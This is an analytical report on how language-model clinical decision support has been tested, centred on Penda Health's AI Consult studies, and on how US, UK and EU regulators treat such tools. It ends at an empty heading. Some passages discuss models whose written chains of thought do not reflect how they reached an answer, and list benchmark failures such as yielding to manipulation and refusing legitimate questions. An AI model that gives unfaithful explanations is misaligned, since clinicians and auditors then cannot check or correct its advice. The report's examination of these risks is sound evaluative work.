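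### Past records and shadow deployment

AI Consult was already in use in clinics when the main studies of its safety began. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers. These officers have three years of training and a supervised internship, and they see most patients without a doctor. The software sends the officer's notes to a general-purpose OpenAI model, which comments on the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to request the comments.

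Reviewing records lets researchers judge a model's advice on real cases, including badly written notes. Two reviews of AI Consult's first version reached very different conclusions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own team checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the officer's final notes. The tool also helped in 118 encounters, where the final notes no longer contained a risk from the officer's first draft.

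Chance is very unlikely to explain the disagreement. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 100 cases would include none. More likely, the reviewers had different standards or the tool had changed. Either way, a small audit by the organisation that runs a tool is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Records also contain only what somebody chose to write down, and they cannot show how a new system would affect clinicians who have never used it.

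Shadow deployment runs a system on live cases but hides its output from those giving care. It tests whether the software works with real data at real speed. Penda built shadow deployment into the second version of AI Consult, which launched in January 2025 and runs automatically. It marks each stage of a visit green, yellow or red, and officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue. Half of the officers saw the alerts, while the system only logged them for the other half.

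Penda compared officers who could see the alerts with officers whose alerts were hidden. At first, both groups ended roughly 35–40% of visits with a red problem unresolved. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so the trouble was in how officers received and used them.

Two deaths show why that difference matters. In the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the system logged several red alerts that nobody could see. In the other group, an infant died after the system recommended oxygen. Red alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

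### AI Consult in live care

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups of officers across 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They report 39,849 visits in their abstract, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

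These are relative reductions from high error rates. By the paper's calculation, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and about 49% with it. The ratings were also inconsistent, since pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance.

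The study's results improved after Penda began a campaign in March to get officers to use the advice. In February, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. That month, engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. During the campaign, colleagues coached the officers, managers asked them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and each officer learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. A clinic that installs the same model without such a campaign may see reductions as small as those in February.

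However, the physicians rated notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. By the end, notes in the AI group had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

The evidence about patients' health was limited. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients responded. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek more care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took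 part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

A larger test of patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days.

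| | Earlier study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Efforts to increase use | Coaching and individual feedback from March | No additional incentives |
| Quality judged from notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
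| Patient outcome, with and without AI Consult | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |

The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. The raw rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results probably differ in direction because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, which gave the groups very different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. This makes a large benefit unlikely, though a small one is possible.

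Better notes did not lead to clearly better outcomes, which is harder to explain. One reason is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little to improve. Another is that officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool. In that study, officers who saw the alerts had begun to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared.

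Two weeks may also be too short for the main outcome to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult's help. If the child had gone home undiagnosed and seemed well for two weeks, the trial would have recorded no treatment failure. A single case cannot show how often the trial would miss such a benefit.

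The less favorable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Antibiotic use in patients with fever was similar in both groups, as was the management of high blood pressure and malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

The experts rated 42 of the 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as "safe", but its discussion includes the caveat that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

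### Other randomised trials

The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes it as one of the first in the world to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients. Not all randomised trials of language models measure patient outcomes. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers randomised 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, but the physicians answered questions about five written cases rather than treating patients.

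In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that prepared real patients for a specialist visit. According to *Accountability for large language models in health care*, the trial randomised 2,069 patients and involved 111 specialists at two health centres. The chatbot cut the average consultation from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes, and patients found communication easier. Shorter consultations matter in a crowded clinic, but we can't tell from the time alone whether the doctor was better prepared or missed something.

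Researchers have to choose between outcomes that are easy to link to the model and outcomes that matter most to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives mortality as an example of a meaningful measure that many other factors also influence. Consultation time matters less to patients but is easier to link to a chatbot, which can change it the same day. So far, the best trial result for language models in live care concerns time, while the best trial of patients' health found no significant benefit.

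### Adoption without evidence of benefit

A tool can be widely used without being useful. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a university hospital in Brussels built into its records system. Clinicians can ask it to summarise a patient's history, find information or draft a note. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital made it available across all departments. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

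The researchers chose not to measure clinical outcomes or time savings, because that would have required a controlled study. This was reasonable for a first deployment, but it weakens the abstract's conclusion that patterns of use show "consistent value". Clinicians may return to a tool because it is convenient, and usage figures include conversations that produced a wrong summary nobody checked. The assistant reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents about a patient and the ten most recent from elsewhere, so an important older letter may never reach the model. Usage figures would not reveal this. User feedback might, but clinicians gave less of it after the pilot.

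Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. *The Daily Dose* (2026) evaluates a system that emails radiation oncologists a summary of the day's patients. The study's main outcomes were users' ratings of, for example, usefulness and time saved. Users felt better prepared but reported occasional inaccuracies. At Penda, all 36 officers with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the quality of their care, but the trial found no significant effect on treatment failure.

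Low use is just as hard to interpret. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department pilot in which the system caused no apparent safety problems, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. They may have found the advice poor, or good but too slow to be worth the interruption.

### Why results may not transfer

Even a good trial tests only one system in one place with one group of patients. Penda is a private urban network with regular audits and feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more where care is worse. But such clinics may lack the electronic records, fast connections and managers that got officers to use the tool, so the benefit could equally be smaller. AMIE's patients in Boston were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, over half of whom were above 60.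 The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed much longer conversations because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to discuss.

A system also gets less information in real care than in a test. In three of the 12 safety reports from the earlier Penda study, AI Consult could not have helped, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early. Some unsuitable patients will also use a system that its developers have tested only on suitable ones. In Boston, two patients passed the screening, but it emerged during the chat that they wanted help with a pregnancy or mental health concern.

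Updates to the model are a third difficulty. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality and pooled the results, but each version completed only about 50 conversations. Zero safety stops in 50 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The Penda trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was out of date by the time the results appeared. Newer models probably give better advice, but they could still do worse in the same clinic if they take longer to answer. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it had found that officers could not use advice that came too late.

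It is impractical to run a trial with 10,000 patients for every model update. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the cheaper tests, including those on past records and in shadow deployment, on each new version, and to run new trials when a change could alter how clinicians work or which patients use the system.

### What the evidence covers so far

The scoping review by Ferreira and Rosa shows that this evidence is uneven. Of its 78 studies, 27 concerned decision support, 21 documentation and summaries, 20 communication with patients, six biomedical research and four administration. Only six were controlled trials, and few of the 78 measured safety outcomes directly. Fewer than three studies came from sub-Saharan Africa, though the review's search ended in April 2026, before the Penda trial appeared.

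The reported benefits are mostly more efficient documentation and better text, which come from some of the less risky uses. Even for these uses, most estimates of time saved come from controlled tasks, and checking the output can use up the time that drafting saves. Ferreira and Rosa propose requirements for higher-risk systems that influence diagnosis or treatment, but describe them as provisional until studies in real care can validate them. AI Consult now has far stronger evidence than most such systems. That evidence supports better notes and mostly sound alerts, but does not demonstrate an improvement in patients' health.

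Evidence is scarcest for uses where a model would have the least supervision. Graham and colleagues propose that clinicians should at first approve everything a system produces, later let it work within set limits while they watch, and let it work alone only after substantial evidence that it is safe. With AI Consult, a clinician made every decision. AMIE spoke to patients directly, but a physician watched each conversation and another clinician saw the patient afterwards. Neither study can show what would have happened without those clinicians.

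## What do medical-device regulators require?

Regulators start to demand evidence for a product when it counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. No law requires a developer to run a trial like Penda's just because a product contains a language model. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes an FDA paper's statement that FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". GenAI, or generative AI, covers systems that produce text, images or other content, including language models.

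### How intended use turns software into a device

US law can treat products built on the same language model differently. Software that drafts letters to insurers is administrative, which the law excludes from the definition of a device. Software that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject is a device. Software that suggests antibiotics to doctors may or may not be a device, depending on an exemption for decision support.

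When regulators determine a product's intended use, they can consider its advertising and the way it works as well as the maker's stated purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to look at realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims. OpenEvidence's notice that its service is not a diagnostic platform is therefore evidence of intended use but not conclusive, especially since clinicians do use the service for diagnosis.

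A general-purpose product that makes no medical claims is not usually regulated as a medical device. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, and that Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A small company that sells a chest-pain checker to the public would probably need authorisation, but a general chatbot, perhaps running on the same model, can answer the same question without review by a device regulator.

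The usual defence is that the FDA would otherwise have to regulate search engines and encyclopaedias. That argument works well for reference material, but less well for a chatbot that takes in a person's medical records and gives advice about that person.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to tasks such as administration. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses a user's data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before releasing it.

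### The US exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

| | What the law requires | What it means for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor | A model that reads X-rays fails, but one that reads the radiologist's written report may pass |
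| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines | Most text-based tools for clinicians pass |
| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A tool that advises patients fails, however well it explains its advice |
| 4 | The professional can "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software | This depends on what the tool shows, to whom, and how much time they have |

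Developers normally judge for themselves, without applying to FDA, whether a product meets the criteria for not being a device. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold legally, but it is a device, and its developer may need FDA's authorisation first.

### The January 2026 guidance

Only Congress can change the criteria, but FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets them. In the 2022 guidance, FDA considered software that offered one specific diagnosis or treatment to be directing the clinician instead of supporting them. This gave developers a reason to present a list of options even when only one made sense.

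FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, and FDA could reverse the policy. But the revision suits language models, which often answer a question with one recommendation and a paragraph of reasons.

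The relaxation doesn't extend to time-critical decisions. A clinician alerted that a patient is having a stroke may have no time to review the evidence behind the alert, even if the software provides it. The same explanation could therefore be enough in a clinic but not in an emergency department.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers whether software is meant to support a professional's judgement or to replace or direct it, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice. These tests concern what the software is designed to allow and don't require the developer to show that clinicians actually check the advice.

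### Could a chain of thought meet the fourth criterion?

The answer depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the clinical basis of a recommendation, which consists of the facts about the patient, the guideline or study that applies to them, and the steps from these to the conclusion. It could also mean the model's internal computation that produced the text.

The clinical reading better fits the purpose of the criterion. Congress wanted professionals to be able to reach their own decision, and a doctor can check a dose against the patient's kidney function and a published guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also mostly supported this reading. It recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's general logic, the data behind it and its performance in validation, and that the output identify the patient information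 it used and any that was missing. Developers can do all of this without providing a trace of the computation behind each answer.

On the clinical reading, a chain of thought could help meet the criterion if it names facts the clinician can find in the record and sources the clinician can open. A statement like "Guidelines recommend anticoagulation" would not be much use because it gives the clinician nothing to check. If the clinician has only two minutes, a long chain could be worse than a short table of findings and citations.

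But the criterion might then accept an unfaithful explanation. In the earlier example of the suspected lung clot, a physician can confirm the swollen calf and the long flight, apply the usual clinical rules and agree that a scan is sensible. The physician has independently reviewed a good clinical basis for the scan without learning that the recommendation depended on the referral letter.

One argument for the stricter reading is that the law refers to the basis for the software's recommendations, and reasons that had no influence on a recommendation are arguably not its basis. This argument is strongest when the model relies on a statistical pattern that no clinician could check and then writes a conventional medical rationale. A developer who knew this was happening would have trouble claiming that the rationale showed the basis of the advice. I expect most cases to be decided on the clinical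 reading, though, because FDA can compare an explanation with a guideline far more easily than with a model's internal activity.

Meeting the criterion also takes the product out of FDA's premarket review, so nobody at the agency tests whether the advice is accurate. Perversely, a readable chain of thought could therefore help a product avoid the tests that would reveal that its reasoning is convincing but wrong. The exemption makes sense if clinicians check the advice, but otherwise it offers patients little protection.

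### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out the agency's early thinking on generative products that count as devices. FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The paper poses 26 questions for public comment.

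FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices still indicates where the agency is heading. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take a while. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later.

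The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. The levels of independence are giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the examples that Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both outputs are only text. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection is ranked as lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

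Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares this with the standard engineering method of calculating risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when fewer people can stop it. The substitution is imperfect, because an accurate system that acts alone could cause less harm than a poor one whose advice a tired clinician accepts without checking.

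FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. An answer can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". A conversation that starts with general information can also drift into instructions, so FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations instead of single replies. For software that advises people where to seek care, it is looking at both too little and too much urgency, since sending everyone to the emergency department also causes harm. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

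### "Talk to your doctor"

Accounts differ on whether FDA thinks a developer can make an answer less directive by adding "talk to your doctor". Innolitics reports that FDA thinks this does not work. Hall Render says more cautiously that the line "may not" make an answer less directive, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes the agency as still considering the point. The difference has no immediate legal effect because FDA's paper is not binding.

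FDA is right that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. "Take four more units of insulin tonight and talk to your doctor" still tells the patient to take four more units tonight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that criticises much of FDA's paper, calls this position correct in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). But it complains that FDA tells developers only what fails to make an answer less directive, without giving criteria for what would succeed.

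### Ten things to benchmark

FDA is considering an approach to testing that borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient they might meet, so they test a range of skills and then watch the doctor practise under supervision. For software, the equivalent of the examination would be benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a developer would choose according to the product's use and risk:

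| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Late escalation, false reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Yielding to manipulation, refusing legitimate questions |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence where the evidence is contested |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Missed contraindications and drug interactions |
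| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Poor follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Wrong doses or units, accepting implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Unclear language, encouraging automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different advice when the wording changes |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects or levels of literacy |
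| Autonomy | Planning and acting | Missing an error in another tool, skipping a human check before an irreversible step |

Several of these ten elements would have revealed known problems. For example, the conflicting advice about two similar headaches in the Oxford trial was a failure of consistency. But none of the elements tests whether a written explanation is faithful, so a product could do well on all ten even if its chains of thought bore little relation to how it reached its answers.

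The FDA wants developers to test the final product as people will use it, not the underlying model alone. This is sensible because prompts, retrieval and guardrails can greatly change an answer. Developers would set the passing scores in advance, and the experts who score the answers would be independent of the makers of both the product and the model. Another language model could do the scoring if it met the same standard of independence, which would make testing far cheaper. But it could miss the same errors as the model it was scoring, so human experts would still need to check a sample.

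The Chamber of Commerce objects to the comparison with doctors. It argues that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and that FDA should ask how reliably a device performs specific tasks under its intended conditions. Its concern about the word is reasonable. A doctor who passes a broad examination can usually handle a slightly different question, but evidence from exam-style tests suggests that it is unsafe to assume the same of language models.

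Lenz objects, on more practical grounds, that FDA does not explain how to write a clear specification of what a product must do when the product is software whose outputs vary. Benchmarking and later clinical tests, which are roughly what device makers already call verification and validation, both depend on such a specification.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

FDA accepts that benchmarks may not predict how a product performs in care, so it proposes a further stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five methods in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients to the system. All of them have close parallels in the studies of AMIE and AI Consult:

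1. Retrospective evaluation uses real patients' past data, as the reviews of Penda's records did.
2. Shadow deployment is the method that Penda used with half of its officers.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as in Google's early tests of AMIE.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the system's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial.

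FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. That seems right for a low-risk tool, but if the evaluation of AI Consult had stopped at clinician adjudication, the tool would have looked more useful than it proved to be in the randomised trial. The Chamber asks FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough, and Covington points out that FDA has not said how much evidence it would require for each region of the risk grid.

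When a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These standards are very different, because where ordinary care contains many errors, as it did in the Penda clinics, a device could match the median clinician and still often be wrong.

### Relying more on monitoring after sale

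The paper's most consequential idea may be that the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if its maker did more post-market monitoring. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to prepare devices for FDA review, and the exchange would save its clients money before launch. Even so, its point about rare harms is a good one, because the Penda trial was too small to detect them and an affordable premarket trial probably would be too.

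The drawback is that patients use the device while its maker is still finding the problems. Monitoring also has to be good enough to find them, and the conflicting reviews of AI Consult's advice suggest that a maker could miss many if its own staff check small samples.

The FDA might not go through with it anyway. Lenz recalls that earlier guidance already let post-market data fill some gaps in evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

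Monitoring matters more when a device relies on another company's model, because that company may change the model without involving the device maker. FDA asks how makers should detect such changes. It also suggests a voluntary file in which a model's developer could confidentially tell FDA about its training data, known failures and plans for updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. This arrangement would suit a company like Google, whose licence terms for MedGemma are designed to keep it from becoming the manufacturer. However, a secretive developer has little reason to join a voluntary scheme.

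### What the comments disagree about

FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is over who should be responsible for safety and performance. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to hold developers responsible because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

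This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a clinic has neither the data nor the access to investigate, but less so for problems with how people use it. Penda's unresolved red alerts fell after managers and colleagues changed how officers worked, which a distant developer could not have done alone. Owens takes a middle position that vendors must supply products that keep working, and hospitals must vet them and use them responsibly.

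The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but fears that under a grid, a small difference in how a tool is described will bring a much heavier burden, and that companies will design their products around the boundaries. It also asks FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. FDA is considering this presumption because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is right. The Chamber replies that information for a patient to discuss at a future visit is much safer than an instruction to change a medicine now.

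Both points can be true. The Chamber's example describes a tool whose output reaches a clinician before anyone acts on it, and FDA is most concerned about cases where it doesn't. A rule based on who would check the output, and whether they would be able to, would resolve most of the disagreement.

The argument over monitoring predates the paper. When FDA asked earlier about tracking AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted FDA to keep to its existing rules. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described a similar split. The device makers' association AdvaMed thought FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways for generative products.

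### UpDoc

FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), a device that includes a conversational system and helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025. The developer used the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc's software produces insulin instructions for patients. A healthcare provider enters a treatment plan for each patient, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing, speaking or using a connected monitor. UpDoc's cloud software consists of a Conversation Service, which UpDoc calls its agent, and a Clinical Service. The software computes the insulin instructions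 from the provider's settings and sends them to the patient through the app.

The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. FDA also approved a plan for future changes, which lets UpDoc add languages, new ways to enter data and new dosing features without a new submission. Every change must keep the dosing deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged.

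FDA does not cite the split between conversation and dosing as its reason for clearing the device, but the split seems to have helped. The older device that UpDoc used for comparison, d-Nav, also gives insulin instructions based on a provider's plan. FDA recorded the two products' intended use, users and settings as the same. The only difference in its comparison table is the list of supported insulins, and the table does not mention the conversational agent. If a language model had chosen the doses, the comparison would have been much harder, and FDA would probably have wanted more evidence. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and tests of whether people could use the product safely.

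The design also makes the dose easy to audit. An investigator can recompute it from the recorded inputs and the provider's settings, without relying on a model-generated explanation.

Errors in the conversation can still lead to a wrong dose. If a patient says "one hundred and eighteen" and the software records 180, the dosing logic will calculate a dose for the wrong reading. The provider's maximum dose limits the harm. FDA's summary describes testing with users but gives no error rate for readings that patients report by voice.

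### Has FDA authorised a generative AI device?

After the August paper, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc as proof that a narrow language-model function supervised by a clinician can get clearance.

The most likely explanation is a difference in definition. FDA counts a device as generative only if generative AI is "integral" to its output or functionality, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Fixed rules produce UpDoc's main output, an insulin instruction, and FDA's summary does not mention generative AI or language models. Conversation is still arguably integral to an app that patients talk to. Either way, UpDoc is not a precedent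 for letting a language model make the clinical decision.

FDA has given "breakthrough" status to generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for radiologists. This status speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. FDA's TEMPO pilot programme, by contrast, exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Patients in the programme can therefore receive care from a generative system before FDA has authorised any such device.

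### The United Kingdom

Britain is reconsidering its whole framework. In September 2026, an independent commission published its recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a document from the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The commission considered transparency, accountability, clinical practice and how hospitals govern the tools they buy, as well as devices. Its mission was also to attract investment and help make the NHS the world's most AI-enabled health system, aims that can conflict with caution.

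The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October and set out initial steps for each, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law, so until new legislation takes effect, developers' transparency duties come from the existing device regulations and, for products the NHS uses, from NHS clinical safety standards.

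General-purpose models remain difficult to classify. The MHRA said in 2023 that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer adapts it for a medical purpose or claims that it can serve one, and unlikely to be one if the developer makes no such claim. The United States draws the same boundary, which leaves a regulatory gap in both countries when people ask an ordinary chatbot about their symptoms. Britain has moved faster on monitoring, with stricter post-market duties for device makers taking effect in June 2025.

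### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose, but it has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, a medium-risk class, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The software falls into class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and into class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A decision-support tool that explains its advice very well might need no review in the United States but still need an independent assessment in Europe.

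The regulation also requires software to be repeatable and reliable in line with its intended use. This requirement is straightforward to meet for UpDoc's dosing rules but harder for a model that may answer the same question differently on different days.

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, or a safety component of such a device. Makers of these systems must also build in automatic logs, allow for human oversight that accounts for automation bias, and make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

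These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, the Commission proposed regulating medical devices mainly through device law instead of applying the high-risk rules to them directly.

In Europe, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. These include giving technical information to companies that build on their models, with exceptions for some open-source releases. FDA has suggested a voluntary file that would cover some of the same information.

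The AI Act does not prescribe any particular form of explanation, such as a chain of thought. A manufacturer could try to satisfy the transparency duty with accuracy figures, a list of known failures and clear instructions for use. The automatic logs must help people trace how a system operated, but they can record every input, output and software version without including any reasons for the advice.

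## Which records of a model's reasoning can be audited?

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with kidney failure breaks her hip. The hospital's decision-support system recommends morphine at the usual dose, her doctor agrees, and that night a nurse finds her drowsy and breathing slowly. The body turns morphine into active by-products that the kidneys normally clear. In kidney failure, the by-products build up and can slow breathing dangerously, so doctors often choose another opioid, such as fentanyl, or give much less morphine.

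The patient's file held two results for eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. That morning's result was 14, which means kidney failure. A result from two years earlier was 62, which would not normally call for a lower dose of morphine. An ambulance note added that she had tolerated morphine before. The system may never have received the new result, or it may have received both and used the old one. It may have given too much weight to the note, or failed to connect morphine with kidney function. The recommendation looks the same in every case, even though each fault needs a different repair.

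An auditor might have five kinds of record to work with:

| Record | What the auditor might find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | "eGFR 62, no dose change needed" | Whether that morning's result ever reached the model |
| Vendor's summary, or an explanation written afterwards | "Morphine suits severe pain from a fracture" | Whether the kidneys played any part |
| Cited sources and patient data | A guideline on pain relief, and the result of 62 with its date | Whether the answer depended on either |
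| Logged steps | The first step received both results and passed on only the 62 | Why it chose the older one |
| Readings of internal activity | Only a weak signal associated with kidney failure | Whether a stronger signal would have changed the answer |

### The case for keeping records

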